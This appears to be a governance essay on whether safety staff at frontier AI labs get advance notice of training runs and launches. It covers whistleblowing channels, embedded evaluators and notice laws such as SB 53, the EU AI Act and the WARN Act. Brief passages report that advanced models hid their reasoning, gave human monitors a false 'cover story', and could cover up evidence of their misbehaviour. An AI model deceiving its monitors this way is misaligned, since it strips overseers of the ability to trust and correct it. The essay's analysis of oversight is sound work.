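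The logs must also be trustworthy, because a record that an agent can alter is poor evidence that no run took place. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and its tests that year found new weaknesses in the internal monitoring of Anthropic and OpenAI. The January date is also only a target, and Anthropic postponed another goal on the same roadmap, a study of highly secure computing, from May to September 2026.

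### Combining the signals

Several unreliable signals can add up to fairly good coverage. Suppose Ana has a 0.6 chance of hearing about a project through a request for an evaluation, 0.5 through the launch calendar and 0.4 through colleagues. If the signals are independent, she misses the project only when all three fail:

chance of hearing = 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.88

These numbers are made up, and a signal counts only if it arrives before the decision takes effect. Suppose one project in five is secret, and each signal about a secret project has only a 0.1 chance of reaching her. Her chance of hearing about a secret project is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. Her overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.76.

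The average is as high as 0.76 because four fifths of the projects are ordinary, and it gives a small update to an old product the same weight as a model that could automate research. In 100 projects, Ana would miss about 10 of the 80 ordinary ones and 15 of the 20 secret ones. If the company keeps its most capable models secret, as it has good reason to do, most of the projects she misses are the ones she would most want to know about.

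Her own experience would also mislead her. She would hear of about 76 projects, roughly five of them secret, and might conclude that the company runs about 7% of its projects in secret when the true figure is 20%. She couldn't correct the estimate because she couldn't count the projects she never heard of.

Assuming that the signals are independent also overstates Ana's coverage. If a single clearance decision controls all three, they tend to fail together. In the worst case, every project that reaches Ana through a weaker signal also reaches her through the strongest one, so her coverage is 0.6 for ordinary projects, 0.1 for secret ones, and 0.5 overall.

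Adding more weak signals helps little. If each had a 0.1 chance of alerting Ana to a secret project, she would need about 20 independent signals to be as well informed about those projects as she is about ordinary ones. A single step that even secret projects could rarely skip would help more. If that step had a 0.9 chance of alerting her, independently of her other three signals, her coverage of secret projects would rise from 0.27 to about 0.93.

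## What staff can do with notice when they cannot delay a decision

On 2 June Ana learns that her company will launch a model on 20 June. She has no authority to delay the launch, so she has 18 days to persuade the people who do. Planning her tests, running them, writing them up and getting those people to hear her case would take 22 days, so she has to shorten the work or try something else. The times below are rough estimates for someone in her position.

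| Route | Lead time it needs | Likely cost to the person | Documented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster testing | 9 to 17 days for a written result | Long hours | The one-week tests of GPT-4o |
| Written objection | A day or two, longer if it rests on new tests | Some goodwill | Staff feedback on Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Escalation to executives or the board | About five days | Trust of her own manager | An employee telling an OpenAI director about the GPT-4 test in India |
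| Collective pressure | Days if staff are already organised, otherwise weeks | Low in a large group | OpenAI staff demanding Altman's return in 2023 |
| Declining to take part | Any time before the work is done | Reassignment, perhaps the job | No clear public case |
| Resignation | None | Salary, unvested shares and access | Jacob Coxon leaving Anthropic in 2026 |
| Lawful disclosure | Weeks or months for an authority to act | Possible retaliation and legal fees | A 2024 letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission |

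### Tests, objections and escalation

Preparation is the best way to speed up testing. If Ana's team has its tests ready before the notice arrives, and automation halves the ten days of testing, she has a written result by the end of day nine and nine more days to get someone to act on it. She can also use the first days to agree with leaders on what will happen if the result is bad. OpenAI's preparedness team did this for GPT-4o by agreeing with senior leaders on an earlier model to fall back on. Leaders are probably more willing to accept such a condition before anyone knows the results.

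Companies seem to have responded more to findings than to opinions. OpenAI's August 2026 finding about Astra's cyber capabilities led the company to introduce new safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also slowed the release, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI's safety framework already tied this kind of finding to stricter precautions, so the testers didn't first have to convince the company that it mattered.

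A written objection is quicker and leaves a record that someone raised the risk. At Anthropic, criticism of a draft Risk Report goes to the two executives who make the decision and then to the board. But Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for every launch, and an email to the head of product may get a reply without changing the decision.

Staff can escalate a concern to people with more authority, but they can easily do so too late. When an OpenAI employee told a director about the GPT-4 test in India, the test was already under way. Two weeks' notice might have given the board a chance to object before anyone outside the company used the model.

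### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic also has a formal channel for staff who think the company has broken its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the rules for this channel in December 2025, and AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, describes the main ones. A report goes roughly like this:

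1. An employee who is unsure whether something counts as a breach can ask informally.
2. If she still suspects one, she can file a report, anonymously if she prefers, through NAVEX, an outside reporting service.
3. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan. If it concerns the officer's own behaviour, it goes to Anthropic's president instead.
4. The officer updates the board on substantial cases and overall trends, a duty that Anthropic wrote into its scaling policy in 2024.
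5. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against the person who reported.

The choice of recipients is a weakness because neither is very independent. The officer is one of the two people who approve Risk Reports, so a complaint about an approval may go to someone who gave it. The alternative recipient, president Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister. However, AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting system.

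A bigger limit for Ana is that the channel covers only breaches of the policy. If Anthropic approved a Risk Report that relied on marginal risk without asking the board and the Trust, that would be a clear breach, but starting a large pretraining run without telling most of its safety staff would break no rule, even if they thought it unwise. The channel also covers less whenever the company loosens the policy. Anthropic dropped its commitment on adequate safeguards in February 2026, so an employee may no longer be able to report a plan to train without them as a breach.

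### OpenAI's broader channel

OpenAI staff who think a lawful launch is unwise can report their concern without alleging a breach. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns", which can be about gaps in testing, weak safeguards or a new risk from a model's capabilities. OpenAI encourages staff to start with ordinary discussion, but they can go to the compliance team at any time, or to the company's Integrity Line, which has taken anonymous reports since April 2024.

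The compliance team then consults experts on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the appropriate people have already dealt with it. OpenAI says the process is "not considered a formal investigation".

This kind of review would have suited the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, in which Murati received a false account of what the lawyers had said. It would help Ana much less if the executives had read her results and still wanted to launch.

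The process may also be too slow. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. Even if the 30-day target applied, Ana could report on 2 June and get no update until 2 July, 12 days after the launch.

Both companies forbid retaliation, but AIWI warns that internal policies don't create enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so, and that standard American employment terms give managers wide discretion. It also cites US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures showing that in 2021, 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, and 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. The two percentages probably describe different populations, since one counts successful cases and the other counts retaliation, so they are a poor basis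 for comparing the risks of reporting internally and going straight outside the company. Neither figure measures the share of internal reporters who suffer retaliation.

### Collective pressure and refusal

OpenAI's employees had no notice of Altman's dismissal in 2023, but almost all of them demanded his return. Their demand helped reverse the dismissal because the company could hardly function without them.

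Staff pressure for caution has been gentler. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, so their subordinates probably risked little by signing too. The statement didn't ask any company to stop a training run or a release.

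By September some AI workers were directly urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the group, encouraged people who kept their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

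Some of that leverage comes from hiring. thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Candidates could make advance notice rights more common this way, but far too slowly to affect a launch on 20 June.

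Ana could also refuse to do her part, for example by declining to sign a test report. OpenAI protects employees who refuse to participate in misconduct, but a lawful launch isn't misconduct, so a manager could treat her refusal as a failure to do her job. There seems to be no public case of safety staff at a frontier developer refusing to work on a particular run or release. Refusal works only if the company can't easily replace the person. Otherwise, someone else will test the model and may be less careful.

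### Resignation and disclosure

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation was the best known of 2026, was a pretraining researcher, not a safety researcher. He announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, only four months of them at Anthropic. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

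Coxon did not reveal a hidden decision, although an Axios headline called him a whistleblower. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared what would come later because, as he told Mills, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He described his decision to leave as mostly gradual and emotional, so advance notice of a particular run apparently played little part in it.

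Four days after the posts, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Altman agreed with it and promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, but he also said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Coxon probably influenced the timing of the executives' statements more than their views. A person who resigns also loses all future notice, so resigning is a poor choice for someone who expects a worse decision next year.

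Staff can also speak out without leaving, at least if they are senior. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. More than two months later, Axios still described him as the company's alignment lead. A junior researcher who spoke out might be more likely to lose their job.

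Employees can also take a concern to an outside authority. OpenAI's policy lets them do this without telling the company first and names the California attorney general's hotline, which takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

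The same year, thirteen current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for better protection. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*, they argued that ordinary whistleblower rules focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Some newer laws go further, but a regulator is unlikely to act within Ana's 18 days, so disclosure would mostly affect later decisions.

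### The Axios account and what followed

In an Axios account of 24 November 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI called their companies' strongest internal models unsafe to release. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or giving human monitors a false "cover story". Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and staff with direct knowledge feared that the executives would put profits ahead of safety.

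Both companies replied that safety could slow them down. Anthropic's spokesperson added that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and pointed to a delay in pretraining a recent model. IBTimes UK notes that the article contained no response from executives to the specific charge about profits. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees.

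Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had made the decision before the article appeared, although the timing makes it look like a response to the staff. Its October share prospectus had already disclosed the delay, and the spokesperson's reply to Axios also mentioned it. OpenAI had also acted earlier, saying on 18 November that it had temporarily halted some training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Inc. Russia.

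Employees could still have influenced these decisions internally before any of them spoke to a reporter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay, which describes the delay as proactive and not a response to any incident. Anthropic's alignment researchers presumably had some influence on the decision, but nothing public shows who proposed the delay or whether anyone had opposed the November date.

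A company's decision not to release a model isn't clear evidence of staff influence either. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release an internal system called Model 2, though employees used it heavily. It explained that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

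The halted rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of staff influencing a decision. Researchers objected to that specific release and got it stopped, though they may not have received any formal notice.

### Whether notice without a veto is worth having

Some critics think safety jobs without power do more harm than good. On this view, Ana's team exists so that the company can say a safety team tested the model. The launch goes ahead anyway, and her work makes it look more careful than it was. OpenAI's defence of the GPT-4o launch gives this view some support. When people complained about the one-week test period, the company replied that the team had finished its tests. That reply would have sounded just as reassuring if nobody had been prepared to act on the results.

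Defenders of notice without a veto reply that executives would choose a veto holder much more carefully, and might prefer someone who rarely objects. Suppose an adviser without a veto spots eight of ten dangerous launches and talks the leaders out of half of those. She prevents four, while a veto holder who spots only three and blocks them all prevents three. The adviser does better as long as she persuades the leaders more than three times in eight. But a veto holder who also spotted eight would prevent all eight.

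So the argument depends on how much worse the appointments would get, and there is very little evidence about this. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, has made two formal requests for a delay, so its members at least don't seem to have been chosen because they would never object.

There is slightly more evidence on persuasion. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra although, as far as outsiders know, the researchers who objected had no veto. The joint safety board had the formal power to refuse the GPT-4 test in India, but Microsoft went ahead without its approval. It is also hard to describe Hubinger as there just for show, since he publicly contradicted the idea that his company had the situation under control.

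On this record, notice without a veto is useful, mainly to people who can use it to produce findings. It has done much less for employees who want training to stop altogether. Anthropic only postponed its next run, and it released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The critics are right that a company can take credit for consulting people it ignored, though this is harder if those people can say publicly that they objected.

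### When using notice makes leaders give less of it

Every leak gives leaders a reason to tell fewer people next time. If each person who hears about a training run has a 1 in 200 chance of telling a reporter, independently of the others, then telling ten people creates about a 5% chance of a leak, and telling 200 creates about a 63% chance. After a leak about an unreleased model, a leader may well decide to tell only ten people.

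Anonymous leaks are especially bad for staff who don't leak. Anthropic and OpenAI may not know which employees spoke to Axios, in which case they can only restrict information for whole teams. Ana could then lose her notice without ever having spoken to a reporter.

Anthropic's stock market listing adds to the problem. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the pretraining delay made headlines, although Tech Trenches cautions that the announcement may explain little of the rise, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. If news of a run can move the share price, an employee who hears it early could trade on it or tip off someone else, so the company's lawyers will want few people to know.

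Developers have become more secretive, but there is no good evidence that leaks about safety are the reason. Anthropic narrowed access to its complete Risk Reports four months before the Axios account, and OpenAI began information tenting even earlier.

It probably matters whether staff use their notice to object internally or to go to the media. OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct, but encourages staff to raise safety concerns internally and protects those who do so in good faith. An objection sent to the compliance team may annoy an executive, but it reveals nothing to competitors. Leaders who respond to it by withholding future notice also create a new risk, because an employee who learns of a launch from the news has more reason to call a reporter than one who got a serious answer.

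## Notice required by law, and how often such duties are met

Company leaders who fear leaks can more easily stop telling safety staff about launches if only the company's own policy, and not a law, requires it. Recent AI rules require developers to give notice about their models, but nearly always to a regulator, the public or a board committee. Older laws entitle employees to advance notice of layoffs and changes at work, and researchers have studied how employers behave under some of these laws.

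| Rule | Who gets notice | When | What employees get | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public and a state emergency office | At release; about every three months for risks from internal use | Protection when they report a danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach 10^25 operations | Nothing directly | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
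| EU code of practice | Evaluation teams, through access to the model | At least 20 business days before release, as a recommendation | Time to test | None of its own; the Commission enforces the Act |
| White House Accord | A committee of the board | No fixed time | An internal safety team with no stated right to information | None stated |
| German Works Constitution Act | The works council | Early enough to influence the plan | Information through elected representatives | Fines of up to €10,000; a dismissal without a hearing is void |
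| US WARN Act | Affected workers or their union, and public officials | 60 days before a mass layoff | Written notice | Up to 60 days' back pay |

### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for employees of AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

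The law requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. Deploying means making the model available to someone outside the company. A developer can therefore comply by posting the report on launch day, which gives no advance notice to a safety researcher who first hears of the model from that report.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. If a company starts using a model internally on 2 January and its next summary is due on 31 March, the state may not learn of it for 88 days. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify what information about internal deployments the company must disclose. The company also has no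 duty to show the summary to its staff.

The whistleblower provisions give employees more. They protect staff in California who are responsible for assessing or managing risk and report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company must tell them about these rights.

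Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A month is too long for Ana, who had 18 days before the launch. She also can't report a dangerous training run unless she knows about it. SB 53 protects her if she passes on information about such a run, but it gives her no right to be told about it.

The law could give Ana such a right indirectly. Every large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and Kodama and Chen note that the commitments in it are legally binding. Suppose Ana's company promised in its framework to tell the head of testing about every large training run 14 days in advance. If it then started a run in secret, the state could fine it up to $1 million. Ana could report the breach to the attorney general, and the company couldn't lawfully punish her for doing so.

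But SB 53 doesn't require the framework to contain that promise, and the prospect of a fine gives companies a reason to leave it out. A company can keep its firmer promises in a separate voluntary policy. The document that OpenAI wrote for legal compliance says only that risk assessment "may" take place during development, and that wording would be hard to breach. A $1 million fine is also only 0.2% of the revenue at which the stricter duties begin.

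New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as much like SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days for reporting incidents. Both deadlines start after an incident has occurred.

California also sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta's complaint, as ITPro reports it, is about OpenAI's incidents and culture, not whether the company kept its safety staff informed.

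### The EU's two-week rule

Of all AI laws, the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice of a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold or the developer learns that it will.

The timing depends heavily on that last clause. A run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips lasts about 29 days by the earlier formula and passes 10^25 operations around the end of day three. A developer that counted two weeks from there could wait until day 17 to notify the Commission. But the developer knew the size of the run when it approved the budget. If it did so on 1 March and training starts on 1 April, notice is due by 15 March, 17 days before the run.

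The Act's drafters evidently meant the earlier date. In a recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, they note that developers allocate compute in advance and can therefore know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks developers to estimate total compute before the main pretraining run begins.

Ana doesn't benefit directly, because the notice goes to the European Commission and the Act doesn't require the developer to give its staff a copy. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Act sets no deadline for adding a model. The few employees who prepare the estimate will learn of the run, but they are more likely to be lawyers and infrastructure engineers than safety researchers.

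The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer training a model only for its own researchers could argue that it owes no notice. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, but it concerns the models that companies now keep internal for months.

The fines are large enough to matter, since 3% is €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in worldwide turnover. But enforcement starts in August 2026, according to Kodama and Chen, so there is hardly any record yet of how well developers comply.

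### Twenty business days for testers

The EU's code of practice explains how a developer can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta has declined and must show compliance another way. The chapter is more useful to safety staff than the Act because it deals with the people who test the models. According to Kodama and Chen, an evaluation team should have adequate access to a model before its release, and the code recommends at least 20 business days.

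Twenty business days are 28 calendar days, six more than the 22 Ana's team needs. OpenAI's testers had far less time for GPT-4o in 2024, about a week, before the code existed. Because the team receives the model itself, a company can't meet the recommendation by announcing a launch date and handing over the model three weeks later.

It is still a recommendation that applies "as appropriate" to the risk, and a developer could argue that automated tests need less time. The period is also counted back from public release, so a team could get its full 20 business days on a model that its colleagues had already used for three months.

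The code also requires signatories to allow open internal communication and let staff challenge decisions about risk. This provision specifies no event that triggers notice and sets no deadline, and a company could satisfy it by letting staff object after a launch. A generous reader might still find an implied right to notice, because staff can't challenge a decision they don't know about.

### The White House Accord

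On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* prints the four commitments. Each company will:

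1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
2. "empower an internal team" to ensure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive reports from the teams and the auditors.

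The text gives the internal team a task but no right to information. It says reports must go to the board committee, and the team will supply much of what the committee receives. Nothing requires executives to tell the team that they plan to train a model, use it internally or release it.

A team could argue that it needs advance notice to do its job, because it can't confirm that the monitoring works during a training run it doesn't know about. This argument is reasonable, and "empower" is a strong word, but the company decides what "empower" means. A company could also meet the second commitment by having the team check the monitoring software once a quarter, without ever discussing future runs.

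The companies have since agreed to form the team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. A rule on who is told about a training run, and when, would fit naturally in those standards, but none of the announced milestones mentions one.

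Enforcement is uncertain too. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes a path toward self-regulation that is in many ways a positive step but leaves other governance questions unanswered. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, might treat a broken public promise as deception. The promise would have to be clear enough to tell whether the company had broken it, and a company that never promised its internal team advance notice would not be deceiving anyone by failing to give it.

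### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They are to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Altman then pledged the same kind of access at OpenAI.

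Anthropic gave METR this access in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but it can't veto publication. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

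These terms are better than the company first wanted. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need approval to publish.

Anthropic's announced terms do not promise METR notice of a training run. METR's people may hear of one from colleagues or find it in internal systems, but nobody has to tell them. They are in much the same position as Ana, except that they can publish a complaint if they learn of a run too late.

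At OpenAI, the four agreements of November 2026 are each about a particular question, and this largely determines what the evaluators can learn.

| Evaluator | Task | When it probably learns of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad assessment of risks, incidents and practices | Possibly beforehand, through colleagues or internal systems |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date | After the run has begun |
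| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Once there are saved copies of the model to test |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | After training, when the tests take place |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by examining the model's internals | By the time its monitoring starts |

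The last column is inferred from the published tasks. Goodfire is the most likely to hear about a run early, since someone has to connect its tools before it can monitor the run. But thezvi thinks its arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. A contractor who learns of a run to help with it isn't well placed to object to it.

### Why critics say OpenAI fell short

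One of the four evaluators, Transluce, plainly agrees that OpenAI hasn't granted employee-like access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI.

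The limits on whom evaluators can talk to matter most for notice. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI gives Apollo's evaluators a list of employees they may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, added that no evaluator can read the company's Slack. An employee would therefore have few ways to quietly tell an evaluator that a large training run starts on Monday.

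Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also think the terms fall short of Altman's pledge and make it easy for the company to hide things. thezvi reports that OpenAI ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information during outside safety work, but he doesn't settle whether the company was justified. Other employees will have noticed the firings and may now hesitate to talk even to evaluators on the approved list. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but most of the restrictions they object to are in the published agreements.

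OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can ask OpenAI to confirm something they heard informally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public. thezvi quotes a useful part of this arrangement, which lets Apollo report the refusal if OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding.

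Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, arguing that a company with the final say over much of an investigation can't call it independent. The article discloses that its publisher's parent company is suing OpenAI. The criticism seems right about employee-like access, but the pilots still have value because METR can learn a lot about one training run without being told about the next.

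The evaluators could still help safety staff whose warnings were not acted on, by raising the same concerns with people who can halt a release. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its complete findings. The evaluators' findings would help with the next decision more often than the current one, because the reports come after the models they describe. In his November essay, Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law. Such a law could also require notice to evaluators and employees, but his outline does not include this duty.

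### German works councils

Employees elect a works council to represent them at their workplace. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, the council has something close to a veto over a few matters, including technology that monitors staff. On many larger business decisions, it can demand early information and argue its case, but the employer decides.

Section 90 of the Act requires employers to inform the council in good time about plans for new technical systems and working methods. Since a 2021 reform, it has explicitly covered artificial intelligence. The employer must also discuss the plans early enough to take the council's suggestions and objections into account. This standard defines lead time better than a fixed number of days does, because it depends on whether the plan can still change. The email Ana received about the launch on 2 June would not meet it, because executives had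 settled the launch in April.

A frontier developer with a German works council would probably have to inform the council before introducing an AI agent that changed how employees work. The duty would rarely cover a pretraining run, which can take place in a distant data centre without changing their daily tasks.

Sections 111 and 112 cover larger changes, such as closing or moving a plant, in companies with more than 20 employees who can vote. The employer must inform the works council fully and negotiate with it over whether and how to make the change. The council can force the employer to accept a compensation plan for workers, but it can't make the employer abandon the change. If management goes ahead without trying to reach an agreement, workers who lose their jobs can claim compensation. German regional courts disagree on whether a council can get an injunction to delay the change until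 talks end.

An employer that gives late, false or incomplete information risks a fine of up to €10,000, which is trivial for a large company. The penalty is different for dismissals. Before each one, the employer must tell the works council the reasons and hear its view, and the council normally has a week to respond. A dismissal without this hearing is void, but if the council is heard and objects, the employer may still go ahead.

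This right requires advance notice but gives no general veto. A manager gains nothing by withholding notice, because the dismissed worker can go to court and keep the job. The sanction doesn't depend on an official deciding to impose a fine, and the worker has a strong reason to raise the lack of notice.

### How well works councils are informed

Germany has no good official count of how often employers inform their works councils in time. Employees have to elect a council before they can use any of its rights, and many workplaces don't have one. The IAB Establishment Panel, a yearly survey of German employers, has found councils in fewer than a tenth of eligible private workplaces in recent years. These workplaces tend to be large, so councils cover a much bigger share of employees, though still less than half.

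The best evidence on timing comes from European works councils, which represent a multinational's employees across several countries and also have a right to be informed and consulted about major changes. In 2018 Stan De Spiegelaere and Romuald Jagodziński of the European Trade Union Institute surveyed more than 1,600 council members. Only a minority reported that management usually consulted them before making its final decision. Members who felt ignored may have been more likely to respond, and the institute has ties to trade unions, but the members would know when the information arrived.

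European works councils also lack the strong German rule on dismissals, so the survey can't show how often employers obey that rule. It is better evidence about duties to consult on broad plans, where the meaning of "in good time" is open to dispute and the penalties are often small.

Representation may not change decisions. The economists Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees representation in decision-making. They compared these companies with smaller ones before and after the law. Workers were no less likely to quit, and improvements in pay, health and job security were small at most. A 2008 reform that introduced shop-floor representation in more companies had similarly limited effects.

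Those outcomes suggest that giving employees information and a voice won't change much by itself when managers keep the final decision. But they are about jobs, so they don't show whether a warning about a dangerous model would change a launch. The same study found slight gains in productivity and company survival, which counts against the common fear that such rights seriously damage a business.

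### The WARN Act

The United States has had a purer notice right since 1989, under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. The Act covers employers with at least 100 workers, not counting most part-timers. They must give 60 days' written notice before closing a site if 50 or more people will lose their jobs. They must also give notice before laying off at least 500 people at a site, or at least 50 if those people make up at least a third of its workforce. The notice must go to the workers or their union, as well as to the state and local governments.

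The Act keeps this right from becoming a veto by forbidding federal courts to stop a closure or layoff because the employer failed to give notice. Workers can sue only afterwards, for up to 60 days of back pay and benefits. An employer that fails to notify the local government can also be penalized up to $500 a day. No federal agency enforces the Act, so workers have to find a lawyer and go to court themselves.

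The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined compliance in a 2003 report. The Labor Department had counted 8,350 mass layoffs and plant closures in 2001, and the GAO estimated that 24% of them, or about 2,000, met the Act's conditions for requiring notice. Employers gave notice in about a third of these cases. The share was higher for closures, at almost half, than for other mass layoffs.

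Some of the two thirds of employers that gave no notice may have acted lawfully. The Act has exceptions, such as for business circumstances that the employer couldn't reasonably foresee, and the GAO could only judge which layoffs appeared to fall under the Act. The data are also 25 years old. But even if half of these employers had a valid excuse, a third of the covered layoffs would still have come without the notice that the law required. An earlier GAO report, from 1993, was subtitled *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act Not Meeting Its Goals*.

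In 1994, the economists John Addison and McKinley Blackburn used national surveys of people who had lost their jobs to compare how much notice workers got before and after the law, and found little sign of a general increase. The surveys relied on workers' memories, and some employers had given notice voluntarily before the law. Even so, the surveys would surely have shown an increase if the law had more than doubled the notice people received.

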